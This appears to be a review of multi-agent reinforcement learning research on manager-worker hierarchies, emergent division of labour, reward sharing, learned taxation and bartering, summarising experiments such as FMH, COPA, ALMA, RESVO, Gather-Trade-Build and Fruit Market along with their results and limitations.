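When workers have no interests of their own, a manager doesn't have to pay them to accept a job. It still has to work out who should do what and tell the workers in a form they can use.

### Workers that want whatever the manager asks

In 1993, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed feudal reinforcement learning, which splits a single agent into managers and workers. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, explains that each level tells the level below what to achieve but not how. The manager chooses goals that bring in reward from the environment, and the worker earns its own reward by reaching them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests the idea as a possible template for delegation among future AI agents.

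In the original version, each manager had only one worker. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) gave a manager several workers that act at the same time. In Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies (FMH), only the manager receives the reward for the task. The manager sends each worker a message that determines what the worker is rewarded for. If the message specifies the red landmark, for example, the worker's reward is minus its distance from that landmark, whether or not going there helps the team.

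M3RL's manager has to pay workers enough to outweigh their existing preferences. FMH's workers have almost no existing preferences, so the manager can change a worker's goal by sending a message, without paying it. Ahilan and Dayan still describe the manager's job as a principal-agent problem, but the manager mainly has to choose the right goals.

Letting one player set another's rewards can help them coordinate. In one example game, two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. If both choose at random, they succeed half the time. If the first player can decide that the second will be rewarded only for choosing A, the second always chooses A, and the first can safely choose B.

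### Telling a worker where to go

Ahilan and Dayan tested FMH in a world with a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees the colour of the target landmark but can't move. The listener can move and sees all the landmarks, but doesn't know which is the target. In the usual version, the two share a reward based on the listener's distance from the target, so the speaker has to invent a signal for each colour while the listener is still learning what the signals mean. In FMH, the speaker is the manager, and each message already stands for a landmark.

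Two further measures make learning easier. The first is pretraining, in which the worker learns for 10,000 episodes while the manager sends messages but doesn't learn. An untrained manager chooses all the goals about equally often, so the worker practises each of them. Without this practice, the manager might abandon a good goal because the worker hadn't yet learned to reach it.

The second measure is to keep each goal fixed for eight steps of a 25-step episode. Otherwise, an untrained manager would keep changing the goal, and the worker would never get near any landmark.

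The comparison methods used a shared reward. In DDPG, each agent learns from its own observations. In MADDPG, each agent also has a critic that receives every agent's observations and actions during training. The table gives the average reward per episode after 100,000 episodes, where numbers closer to zero are better. The last column is for listeners that ignore the messages and go to the middle of the landmarks.

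| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Go to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

With one listener and three landmarks, MADDPG did as well as FMH and learned in less than half the time. FMH did better when there were more landmarks or more listeners. With ten listeners, MADDPG did slightly worse than a strategy of going to the middle, though Ahilan and Dayan ran that case three times instead of the usual ten.

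In the 12-landmark experiment, the worker learned to obey before the manager learned to give good orders. Soon after pretraining ended, the manager began to change goals less often within an episode. It then began to name the right landmark more often, and eventually did so every time. Ahilan and Dayan argue that a worker that follows even bad orders reduces non-stationarity, because the worker is predictable and the manager can learn what its orders lead to.

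Keeping the same goal for more than one step mattered more than pretraining. FMH without pretraining still beat both other methods, but FMH with a new message at every step did only about as well as MADDPG. Sending each message twice was enough to improve FMH greatly. Repeating messages did not help MADDPG, whose messages don't set goals.

Another experiment required more coordination. Three workers had to cover three target landmarks and ignore three decoys, and only the manager could tell which were which. Workers lost reward for bumping into one another. FMH teams covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG teams, and teams trained by the other methods collided over four times as often as FMH teams. FMH teams may have collided less partly because FMH penalised only the workers that collided, while the other methods penalised the whole team.

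When one of the three workers was faster than the others, the manager learned to use that worker well. In a test with two targets nearby and one far away, the manager always sent the fast worker to the far one.

### Hiding the reward from workers

A later experiment tested whether withholding the task reward from the workers helps. In *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025) built a version of level-based foraging with ten agents. An agent that finds food can eat it for an immediate reward or carry it to a fixed delivery point. Delivering food earns no immediate reward but makes the episode longer, which gives all the agents more time to eat.

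A manager sends each worker a goal every five steps. The worker's reward is the manager's advantage, which is how much better the results after the goal was sent were than the manager predicted. The advantage includes the manager's estimate of future rewards, so a worker can be rewarded for a delivery whose benefit comes much later.

On the largest map, teams trained this way had an average return of 1,168. When Marzi and colleagues also gave workers the immediate reward for eating, the return fell to 381. On the smallest map, workers that also received the immediate reward did slightly better (1,682 against 1,467), although results varied widely between runs. Hiding the reward therefore seems to help when immediate rewards lead workers away from a better long-term plan. In a separate exploration task, hiding it made little difference to the final return.

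### A coach with a view of the whole map

A manager can also share the team's reward with its workers and only advise them. In COPA, the method introduced in *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a coach sees the whole world, while each player sees only what is nearby. Every T steps the coach sends each player a strategy, a list of numbers that the player's network uses as an extra input until the next strategy arrives. The coach and players learn together how to use these numbers, which have no meaning set in advance.

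The coach's advice would be useless if players learned to ignore it. Liu and colleagues therefore trained another network, q, to guess a player's strategy from what the player saw and did afterwards. Training increases

E[ log q(z | ζ, s) ] + H(z | s)

where z is the strategy, s is the state of the world when the coach sent it, and ζ is the player's observations and actions over the following steps. The first term is higher when q guesses the strategy correctly, so it encourages strategies that lead to recognisably different behaviour. The second is the entropy of the strategies, and stops the coach from making the guessing easy by always sending the same one. In practice, Liu and colleagues gave each term its own small weight and added both to the usual training objective.

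To reduce communication, the coach can stay silent when its advice has barely changed. At each scheduled update it works out a new strategy for each player, but sends it only if

‖new strategy − old strategy‖ ≥ β

where the double bars mean the distance between the two lists of numbers. Raising the threshold β makes the coach send fewer messages, without any retraining. Liu and colleagues proved that the loss from using old strategies is at most

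2(nηβ + κ) / (1 − γ)

Here n is the number of players, η measures how strongly the team's estimated value depends on a strategy, and κ is the largest error in that estimate. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the expression equals 200(nηβ + κ), so the guarantee is weak unless the estimates are very accurate.

The main test was a resource-collection task. A square map holds six resources, two in each of three colours, and a player can carry only one at a time. Players differ in their speed and in how well they collect each colour. Collecting a resource earns the team up to 9 points, depending on the player's skill, and bringing it home earns 1 more. Sometimes an invader heads for the home. The team gains 4 points if a player catches it and loses 4 if it arrives. Each player can see at most about 4% of the map.

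Liu and colleagues trained players in teams of two to four, then tested them in larger teams with new combinations of skills. The table gives average rewards for teams of five.

| Team | Reward | Communication, as a share of contacting every player at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Attention QMIX, no coach | 96.9 | 0% |
| Attention QMIX, full view every 4 steps | 93.1 | 25% |
| Hand-written greedy rule | 115.3 | not applicable |
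| Attention QMIX, full view at every step | 157.4 | 100% |
| COPA, β = 0 | 175.6 | 25% |
| COPA, β = 2 | 174.4 | 18% |
| COPA, β = 3 | 168.8 | 13% |
| COPA, β = 5 | 149.3 | 8% |
| COPA, β = 8 | 109.4 | 4% |

QMIX is a standard method for training a team with a shared reward, and attention lets it handle teams of different sizes. Under the greedy rule, each player goes for the resource it collects best, and the player nearest the invader chases it. COPA beat the greedy rule by about 50%, and still did well when the coach sent only about half of its scheduled messages. Without the objective that makes strategies recognisable, COPA did only about as well in training as players with a full view and no coach.

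The pattern was the same with six players and in teams where players joined and left during the episode. In the changing teams, COPA scored 124.9, compared with 114.3 for players with a full view and 71.6 for the greedy rule. Performance fell as the coach sent fewer messages, and it fell faster in worlds that changed more.

### Assigning agents to separate jobs

The manager in *ALMA* (Iqbal, Costales and Sha, 2022) allocates work most explicitly. It is a high-level policy trained to assign each agent to a subtask, which low-level policies then carry out. The high-level policy learns from the reward for the whole task, while the agents on each subtask learn from a separate reward for that subtask. Each agent sees only what is relevant to its own subtask, so it has less to learn.

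The number of possible assignments grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ALMA uses two networks to avoid checking them all. The first proposes assignments by placing agents one at a time, taking earlier placements into account. The second estimates the value of 32 of these proposals, and ALMA chooses the one with the highest estimate. Training then makes the first network more likely to propose assignments like the chosen one.

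Iqbal and colleagues tested ALMA in SaveTheCity, where two to five agents protect buildings from fire on a 16-by-16 grid. There is always one more building than agents. Firefighters are best at putting out fires and builders at repairing damage. Generalists can't finish either job alone, but they move twice as fast, stop a fire from doing further damage, and help other agents with the work those agents are bad at. The team succeeds if no building burns down. ALMA reconsiders its assignments every five steps and must learn from experience what each type of agent can do.

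ALMA learned to do this much better than attention QMIX or COPA, neither of which found a reasonable policy in the training time available. Iqbal and colleagues had given COPA information on which objects belonged to which subtask and let its coach communicate as often as ALMA's manager. They also replaced ALMA's high-level policy with a hand-written rule that sent each agent to the nearest building where it would be most useful. Teams using the rule improved faster at first but ended up performing worse than ALMA. Their agents had the same narrow view and separate rewards as ALMA's, so this comparison isolates the value of learning the assignments. Iqbal and colleagues report the results as learning curves, and ALMA's varied noticeably between runs.

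The narrow view was also important. When agents could see everything, ALMA did significantly worse.

This design assumes that subtasks are independent once the manager has assigned the agents. For the team working on subtask i, the next state sᵢ′ must depend only on that subtask's state and that team's actions:

P(s′ | s, u) = Π Pᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, uᵢ)

where s and u are the state and actions of the whole group, and the product runs over all subtasks. This is reasonable for fires in separate buildings. It fails in Shu and Tian's Crafting world, where jobs depend on one another. ALMA also needs a separate reward for each subtask, which Crafting doesn't provide.

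Iqbal and colleagues used battles in the video game StarCraft II to test what happens when the assumption fails. The agents defended a base against several enemy armies, and each army was a subtask. In training, the armies started far apart. When they started closer together in testing, ALMA's performance at first held steady and even improved slightly, probably because agents had less far to go when they changed subtasks. It fell once the armies were so close that agents assigned to one came under attack from another.

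In the same battles, a good manager got much more out of mediocre workers. Iqbal and colleagues put agents trained with a hand-written assignment rule under ALMA's trained high-level policy, which made them about four times as successful. Training both levels together still gave the best results, since the workers then practised in the situations the manager put them in. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) likewise trains delegation and execution together, in language-model research agents.

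### Passing work down a chain

When workers charge different prices, a manager also has to decide when a cheaper one is good enough. *History Matters* studies this with three language models that answer school mathematics problems. Nemotron 3 Ultra (A) is the most expensive and solves about 97% of them, Llama 3.2 3B (B) is cheaper and solves 85%, and Llama 3.2 1B (C) is the cheapest and solves 54%. A can answer a problem or pass it to B, and B can answer it or pass it to C. Each pass costs 5% of the price of the final answer.

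Each episode has 32 problems, with up to three attempts at each. A correct answer earns 1 point, every dollar spent deducts 100 points, and failing all three attempts deducts 1 point.

| | Learned chain | Always use A |
|---|---|---|
| Return per episode | 27.56 | 23.90 |
| Problems solved | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Cost per episode | $0.033 | $0.063 |

The learned policy mostly used B, sent a substantial share of the problems to A and almost never used C. About three of the 3.7 extra points came from lower costs, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the invented prices and on how many points a dollar is worth.

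The rest came from solving more problems. The chain could do better than A alone because it could try a different model after a wrong answer. The researchers had stored one answer from each model to each problem, so asking A again could never turn a failure into a success. The simulation also showed immediately whether an answer was right, which a manager in ordinary work often wouldn't know.

The paper describes delegation as something each agent decides, but in this experiment a single coordinator chose the whole route, and the models couldn't refuse. When the coordinator also received a table of how often each model solved problems of different difficulty, its return hardly changed (27.56 with the table and 27.65 without). With only three models and tens of thousands of problems, it could learn enough about the models by trial and error.

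The researchers then let any model pass a problem to any other, and let several answer at once. The coordinator now had 189 options instead of three. Its return was 25.20, better than always using A but worse than the strict chain. The freer system could follow the same routes as the chain, with a small extra fee for starting each problem, so the chain probably did better because its coordinator had less to learn. In the freer system, several models sometimes answered the same problem, which added to the cost.

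Unwilling agents appear only in a separate experiment. Two agents took turns deciding whether to help each other. Helping lowered the helper's reward by 1 and raised the other agent's by 100. Agents that learned separately never helped. When each agent could offer a unit of virtual money for help, and an agent that was paid had to help, both helped at every opportunity.

### How long to keep an instruction

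Steady instructions helped in several of these experiments. FMH improved greatly when the manager repeated its messages. COPA did best when the coach updated its strategies every four steps, and worse when it updated them every two. Shu and Tian similarly found that longer contracts suit Crafting.

The reasons may differ. In FMH, a steady goal gives an untrained worker enough time to earn some reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that a coach helps most when it makes players behave consistently over time, which could matter even after training.

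Instructions can also last too long. COPA's results got worse when updates came less often than every four steps. In Marzi and colleagues' foraging world, sending new goals every two steps helped on easier maps but could hurt on the largest, where finding and delivering food takes longer. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023) reports that a single agent's learning broke down when its high-level commands could last up to 32 steps, because the learning problem had become too hard. The best duration depends on the job and on how much the workers have learned. Researchers chose the duration in all these teams, so the managers never had to learn when to hold back new instructions. COPA comes closest with its rule for staying silent, but that rule also uses a threshold set by hand.

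### Better information or better management?

A manager can help because it knows something the workers don't, or because it makes better decisions than they would with the same knowledge. Some experiments separate these explanations better than others.

The speaker saw the same colours under every training method, so FMH's advantage can't come from the speaker seeing more. But Ahilan and Dayan decided in advance what each message meant in FMH, while agents trained by the other methods had to work out a code for themselves. FMH's lead therefore combines the benefits of separate rewards and a ready-made language. Giving the same language to agents with a shared reward would show how much each contributes.

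COPA's results are more mixed. Giving every player a full view at all times raised the reward from 96.9 to 157.4, about three quarters of the improvement from adding the coach, so most of the coach's value could be information. But players who received a full view every four steps, as often as the coach sent advice, did no better than players who never got one. The information may have been hard to use because each full view disappeared after one step, while a player keeps the coach's strategy as an input until the next update. Results for the players with periodic full views also varied widely between runs.

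Results differed in the other two worlds where Liu and colleagues tested COPA. In StarCraft battles between Stalkers and Zealots, teams won 12.9% of the time without a coach, 22.1% with a full view every four steps, and 26.1% with a coach, so the extra information again accounts for much of the gain. In a game where robots put out fires, players with a full view did worse than players with a partial one, perhaps because they had more information to learn from. The coach still helped, probably by reducing a complicated view to simple advice.

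ALMA provides the clearest evidence that management helps, because agents in SaveTheCity could have seen everything the manager saw but did better when they saw less. However, the researchers had already divided the work into subtasks and written a reward for each, which is a large part of a manager's job in many organisations.

A hierarchy may also help simply by making agents explore better. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated four-legged robots that had to get through mazes and push blocks. Robots with a high-level and a low-level policy succeeded at tasks where ordinary learners made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues then trained an ordinary learner on the experience that a hierarchical one had collected. With a suitable way of counting rewards over several steps, the ordinary learner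 did about as well as the hierarchical one on three of the four tasks.

This result comes from single robots and may not apply to teams, where a manager also has to stop workers from duplicating or obstructing each other's work. Researchers could run the same test on a team by training unmanaged workers on experience collected by a managed team. If those workers performed as well as the managed team, the manager would have been useful mainly during training, and the team could work without it afterwards.

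## Division of labour without a manager

Agents sometimes divide up work even though nobody assigns it. Their rewards may lead them to take on different jobs, and in some worlds they can also pay one another or trade.

### Cleaning the river

The usual test is Cleanup, a game whose map is half river and half orchard. Waste keeps building up in the river, and apples grow only if someone cleans it. The cleaner the river is, the faster they grow. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats but nothing for cleaning, which it does by firing a beam at the waste. Time spent cleaning is time away from the orchard.

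A self-interested agent therefore has an incentive to stay in the orchard while others clean. If every agent stays there, no apples grow and no agent earns anything. In economics, a public good is a benefit that people can enjoy without helping to provide it, and a free rider is someone who does so.

Besides getting someone to clean, a group must avoid having too many cleaners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each cleaner keeps enough of the river clean for 60 apples to grow, and each picker can eat 30. A group of six gets 120 apples with two cleaners, but only 60 with one cleaner or four.

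### Teams that share their apples

In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided six agents into teams whose members shared their rewards equally. If one member of a pair ate an apple, for example, each got half a point. Nobody told the agents what to do, and each learned separately. The researchers trained every grouping eight times.

| Grouping | Most common roles | Average reward |
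|---|---|---|
| Six individuals | One cleaner, five free riders | Very low |
| Three teams of two | Two cleaners, four pickers | Highest |
| Two teams of three | Two cleaners, four pickers | About the same as teams of two |
| One team of six | Four cleaners, two pickers | High, but below the smaller teams |

The team of six cleans too much, which is surprising because its members all receive the same reward and would all gain if two cleaners moved to the orchard. Their interests don't explain the excess cleaning, so the cause must lie in how they learn.

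One possible explanation is that sharing removes the reason to compete for apples. Suppose an agent in a team of n eats an apple that would otherwise have gone to one of the other five agents, each with equal probability. Its own reward rises by

(6 − n) / 5n

This is 1 point for an individual, 0.4 in a team of two, 0.2 in a team of three and nothing in a team of six. By contrast, growing an extra apple is worth a sixth of a point to each agent, whatever the team size, if all six agents are equally likely to eat it. Individuals therefore have a strong reason to crowd into the orchard, while members of the team of six have none. Teams of two and three are in between, which may be why they moved towards a better balance.

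Team size also affects how fairly agents share the work. Two teams of three can supply one cleaner each. With three teams of two and only two cleaners, at least one team has no cleaner and relies on the other teams' cleaning. If two of the teams supply one cleaner each and every picker eats 90 apples, the members of those teams get 45 points each and the members of the third get 90. Radke and colleagues found more inequality with teams of two than with teams of three, though much less than among individuals.

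They also found that agents may cooperate more than their interests require. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with 30 agents in five teams, each agent knew which team its opponent belonged to. Cooperating lowered an agent's own reward by 1. When an opponent's cooperation was worth 2, agents learned to cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else. When it was worth 5, they cooperated with other teams too, although defecting against them would have earned more reward. An agent that keeps cleaning may likewise not have learned to exploit the others, so a stable division of labour doesn't prove that every agent is doing what is best for itself.

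### Agents that pay each other

Another way to keep an agent at the river is to reward it. Christoffersen and colleagues used a contract that set a reward for each piece of waste removed. In LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020, agents have no contract and learn when to reward one another. Each agent has one function that chooses its actions and another that chooses the rewards it gives to other agents.

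In each learning cycle, the agents play, update their behaviour using both their own rewards and the gifts they received, and then play again. Each giver works out how its gifts changed the others' behaviour and how that change affected the number of apples it ate. If rewarding a cleaner led to more apples for the picker, the picker learns to give more.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, built on this idea in a method called RESVO. Each agent learns what fraction of its reward to keep and what fraction to pass to each of the others. The reward that agent j learns from is

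wⱼⱼ rⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼ rᵢ

where rᵢ is what agent i earned in the game, wᵢⱼ is the fraction that i passes to j, and the sum runs over all the other agents. If a picker earns 10, keeps 0.8 of it and passes on 0.4, the picker learns from a reward of 8 and the cleaner from a reward of 4.

These total 12 because the fractions don't have to add up to 1. RESVO also adjusts each agent's gifts to increase the apples that agent eats, without deducting what the agent gives away. The gifts therefore differ from wages, which an employer has to fund, and from Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts, which only move reward between agents.

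RESVO adds two features meant to keep roles stable. Agents take into account the pattern of shares they have recently received when they act, and training favours patterns that match an agent's long-term behaviour. The researchers also set a number k that limits how many independent patterns of sharing can exist, so in effect they choose how many roles the method looks for.

In Cleanup with two agents, the reward-sharing methods LIO and RESVO both produced one cleaner and one picker, and the picker kept sending rewards to the cleaner. Under LIO, the cleaner also sent rewards to the picker, and the amount it cleaned varied a lot. Two other reward-sharing methods produced almost no cleaning.

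With ten agents on a larger map, agents trained with RESVO earned about twice as much as those trained with LIO over ten runs. Li and colleagues attribute this to fixed roles, arguing that agents who share a job can learn to work around each other only if the same agents keep doing it. The evidence fits this explanation, and adding RESVO's role features to the two weaker methods improved them. But the methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed roles. Li and colleagues also developed RESVO, so they had more reason to tune it than LIO.

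With ten agents, setting k to 2, 3 or 4 worked well. When k was 1, all the agents learned similar roles, and when it was 9, their behaviour became erratic.

Payments don't always go to the agents who make the sacrifice. In the game Escape Room, two of three agents must pull a lever so that the third can leave through a door and receive a reward of 10. Every move carries a penalty of 1. Under RESVO, the lever-pullers paid the agent at the door, rather than the other way round. Li and colleagues suggest that this quickly fixed one agent's role, which left the lever to the others. Payments almost stopped once the roles had settled, but the lever-pullers kept pulling the lever at a loss.

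### Roles among small language models

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) used language models with about two to four billion parameters as agents. Before training, a model choosing individual moves in Cleanup fired the cleaning beam in 96% of its decisions and never turned to face the waste. Reinforcement learning on these moves raised the figure to 98%. The model never earned any reward, so it had no successful behaviour to learn from.

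The researchers gave each model a list of short jobs to choose from, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt. A separate program carried out the job the model chose and hid jobs that were impossible at that moment. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, drafted the list from the game's source code.

All seven agents used the same underlying model, but each had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training could change. In every round of training, the team played several episodes. Each episode's score was

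(team's total reward − average total) / standard deviation of the totals

If four episodes brought in 60, 80, 100 and 120 apples, their scores would be about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Every agent would become more likely to repeat its choices from the episodes with positive scores. An agent that happened to clean a lot in a good episode would clean more in future, while one that happened to eat would eat more. Small accidental differences could grow into roles this way, even though all the agents received the same reward.

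Mao and Perrault checked the agents' roles in only one training run, in which three agents ate apples, three cleaned and ate none, and one hardly moved. The counts they give for the three eaters, 57 to 60 apples each, add up to far more than the team's average of about 93 per episode, so they must come from an unusual episode or a different way of counting.

Separate adapters seem to have been essential. When all seven agents shared one, the team averaged 0.1 apples, because a single set of weights couldn't converge on both jobs. Separate adapters alone weren't enough. When agents wrote their own commands instead of choosing from the filtered menu, all seven ate apples and the team's results varied widely. Each comparison used a single training run.

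The same method gave mixed results in Overcooked, a soup-making game. In one kitchen, a wall separated the two cooks, but each had everything needed to make soup. The pair delivered an average of 6.8 soups per episode, but one cook chose to wait in 72% of its decisions, and neither ever handed anything to the other. In the other kitchen, one cook had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window. The first cook passed ingredients to the second, and the pair delivered 7.6 soups per episode.

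Mao and Perrault also tested each cook alone. In the first kitchen, one delivered four soups and the other two, so both had learned the whole job. The pair delivered more than either did alone, so the cook that mostly waited may have contributed something. In the second kitchen, neither could deliver any soup alone. Removing a partner is a useful test because it shows that the cooks need each other only in the second kitchen, even though the team's reward is similar in both. The results also fit the theory that specialists should have an advantage when generalists can't do the whole job.

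In a third game, reward barely reflected a change in the agents' behaviour. Seven agents ate apples from six patches, and a patch died permanently once they had eaten its last apple. Untrained models killed every patch by about step 200. After training, about two agents harvested while the rest waited, and an average of 2.5 patches survived all 400 steps. The number of apples eaten rose only from 77 to 98.

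All seven agents in Mao and Perrault's version of Cleanup shared one reward, so the cleaners lost nothing by cleaning. Their division into roles therefore shows that agents can learn to coordinate, but not that selfish agents would clean.

### Gatherers and builders

A market can support a division of labour among agents that keep their own earnings. In Gather-Trade-Build, the world that Zheng and colleagues created for the AI Economist, building a house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, which agents can gather or buy. Each house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill.

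Suppose wood and stone each sell for 8 coins a unit. An agent with a building skill of 10 that has gathered one unit of each can earn 10 coins by building a house or 16 by selling the materials. An agent with a skill of 30 can buy those materials for 16 coins and earn 30 by building, a gain of 14. Both agents do better if the weaker builder gathers and the stronger one builds.

The agents learned to work this way even when there were no taxes. They value coins less as they get richer, and dislike labour. An agent with C coins that has done L units of labour has a utility of

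(C⁰·⁷⁷ − 1) / 0.77 − L

The first 100 coins are worth about 44 units of utility and the next 100 about 32. Building takes 2.1 units of labour, gathering or moving 0.21, and trading 0.05. An unskilled builder therefore has little reason to build when it can sell its materials.

All the agents used the same neural network but behaved differently because each could see its own skill and position. In Cleanup, by contrast, the language models needed separate weights because they started with no lasting difference in ability.

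The agents differed in starting position as well as skill. In the main four-agent version, the weakest builder started beside the wood, the next weakest beside the stone, the third weakest near both, and the best in an area with neither. This gave the best builder a reason to buy materials and the weakest two a reason to sell them. Zheng and colleagues name both skill and starting position as main causes of specialisation. Li and colleagues, however, left this world out of their own tests because they saw no significant division of labour in it.

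### Setting taxes while the agents learn

The planner in Gather-Trade-Build sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each tax year, but it doesn't assign jobs. The agents receive equal shares of the tax revenue.

Each agent tries to maximise its own utility under the current taxes, while the planner looks for taxes that produce the best overall result after the agents have responded. If the planner starts learning too early, it evaluates its taxes on agents that haven't yet learned how to respond to them.

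This is why Zheng and colleagues first trained the agents for 50 million steps without taxes. They then trained them for another billion steps with taxes, capping the top rate at 10% at first.

The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It sets the tax rate at income z to

τ(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight that the planner's measure of welfare gives to people earning more than z, a describes the shape of the income distribution around z, and the elasticity e measures how strongly income responds to taxes. If G is 0.4 and a is 1.5, the tax rate is 31% when e is 0.87 and 12% when e is 3.

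In a simple economy where agents make only one decision and don't affect each other, the learned taxes closely matched those set by the Saez formula. In Gather-Trade-Build, they did better than the Saez tax. The table shows the gains on a map of four connected areas.

| Number of agents | Average utility, with more weight on the poor | Equality × total income |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

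The Saez tax was a fairly strong baseline, because Zheng and colleagues tried many elasticities and used the one that worked best. With four agents, the best elasticity was about 3, although a standard estimate from the agents' incomes and taxes gave 0.87. Much of the gap comes from the division of labour. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else, but when the planner raised taxes on high incomes, the best builder bought less wood and stone. This lowered prices and the incomes of gatherers, who earned far too little to pay the higher rate themselves.

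High earners learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years, which worked because the planner's rates fell again above 160 coins. Zheng and colleagues didn't see this behaviour under a tax system modelled on US federal income tax, whose rates keep rising with income. Under such rates, concentrating income in one year can increase the total tax. For example, if income up to 100 coins is tax-free and the rate above that is 50%, an agent that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 50, but it would pay nothing if it earned 100 in each year.

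Other researchers have since rerun this world with language-model agents.

### Learning to barter

The market in Gather-Trade-Build automatically matches buyers and sellers anywhere on the map, and agents start with a currency that already has value. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents could learn to trade with less help. In their world, Fruit Market, agents have no money and must get close to each other to exchange apples and bananas.

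Each episode has five apple farmers and five banana farmers. An apple farmer standing at a ripe apple tree picks two apples in one step, but has only a 5% chance per step of picking two bananas from a banana tree. It gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For banana farmers, the two fruits are swapped.

An apple farmer that wants two bananas therefore waits 20 steps on average to pick them. It could instead pick two apples in one step and swap them, if it found a banana farmer willing to trade. An agent can offer one to three of one fruit in return for one to three of the other. Even at the worst rate, three apples for one banana, the apple farmer gives up fruit worth 3 to it and gets fruit worth 8.

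The agents learned to trade within the first tenth of training. Each grew the fruit it was good at growing and ate the fruit it preferred. When apple and banana trees were equally common, the usual exchange became three apples for three bananas. When apple trees were twice as common, it became three apples for two bananas, so an apple traded for about 0.67 bananas instead of 1.

Johanson and colleagues then varied the number of trees much more widely, from a fifth of the normal level to five times as many, and trained a new population for each setting. As economists would expect from changes in supply and demand, apples generally became cheaper when apple trees were common and more expensive when banana trees were, and higher prices led farmers to grow slightly more apples.

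Changing the reward for eating apples gave stranger results. When the reward rose for all agents, the price of apples rose, but farmers grew hardly any more of them. With apples worth five times as much, many apple farmers ate their own apples for 5 points each, although trading an apple for a banana would have earned them 8. When the reward rose only for banana farmers, neither the price nor the production of apples rose. Banana farmers could have outbid each other for apples but didn't learn to.

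In larger worlds where different fruit grew in different regions, prices varied from place to place. Some agents learned to buy fruit where it was cheap and carry it to where it was expensive. Nobody had assigned them the role of merchant, which became profitable only after other agents had learned to trade.

### What trade needed

Johanson and colleagues tried for years to get trade to appear reliably. They describe what happened when they changed parts of their final design.

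| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No penalty for hunger | Almost no trade |
| No hunger penalty, and farmers can pick only the fruit they are good at growing | Trade appears, but later |
| Agents drop fruit or give it away instead of making offers | Agents almost never use these actions |
| Two offers must match exactly | Some populations hardly trade, and prices often don't follow supply |
| Moving costs nothing | Trade continues, but production hardly responds to price |
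| Moving costs four times as much | Trade largely disappears |
| An older learning algorithm, A2C | No lasting trade, and many agents never learn to feed themselves |

Most surprisingly, the hunger penalty helped agents learn to trade. An agent that hasn't eaten for 30 steps loses 1 point per step until it eats. Trained agents almost never went hungry, so they lost few points to the penalty. But without it, apple farmers spent most of their time waiting for bananas and ate whatever they picked straight away. This left them with nothing to offer, so they never learned to use offers. The penalty gave them a reason to pick apples and carry a few spare ones, which made an accidental first trade much more likely.

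People could trade by dropping or giving away fruit, but a learning agent that gives away an apple loses it at once and gets nothing back unless the other agent has already learned to return the favour. In the final design, both agents state what they want and the world swaps the fruit between them in a single step, so neither can take the other's fruit without giving up its own.

The rule for matching offers also helped agents discover new prices. If everyone is swapping two apples for two bananas, an apple farmer that offers three apples for two bananas can still trade with the same partners, and the environment fills its offer before less generous ones. If offers had to match exactly, the farmer couldn't trade at the new price until a banana farmer changed its offer too.

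Giving agents more freedom could also distort prices. When Johanson and colleagues added an action for accepting someone else's offer, agents traded more. But in all 14 worlds they tested, only one kind of farmer ended up making offers, and the average price moved in that group's favour. In a world with equal numbers of apple and banana trees, banana farmers made the offers and earned almost 1,500 points per episode, compared with just over 1,000 for apple farmers.

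### How much did the agents work out for themselves?

Researchers often call roles and prices like these "emergent", meaning they arise from learning without anyone programming them. The term fits some of the results better than others.

In Cleanup, the agents start with the same abilities, so the rules don't determine which of them will clean. Radke and colleagues found that the same agent took different roles in different training runs. The agents therefore worked out who would do what, though the game offered only two useful jobs. Mao and Perrault's menu went further by listing both jobs by name.

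In Gather-Trade-Build and Fruit Market, researchers set each agent's skills in advance. The agents still had to learn that specialising increased their reward, and the apple farmers who waited for bananas show that they could fail to do so. But because the assigned skills already indicate the best division of labour, these worlds provide weaker evidence that roles arise without prior differences. A version of Gather-Trade-Build with equal skills and equal starting positions would show how much specialisation remained.

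Fruit Market's prices are better evidence of emergence. Both kinds of farmer gain from trading at any price the game allows, so their rewards alone don't determine which price they settle on. The agents still reached prices that reflected each fruit's scarcity, at least when the number of trees changed.

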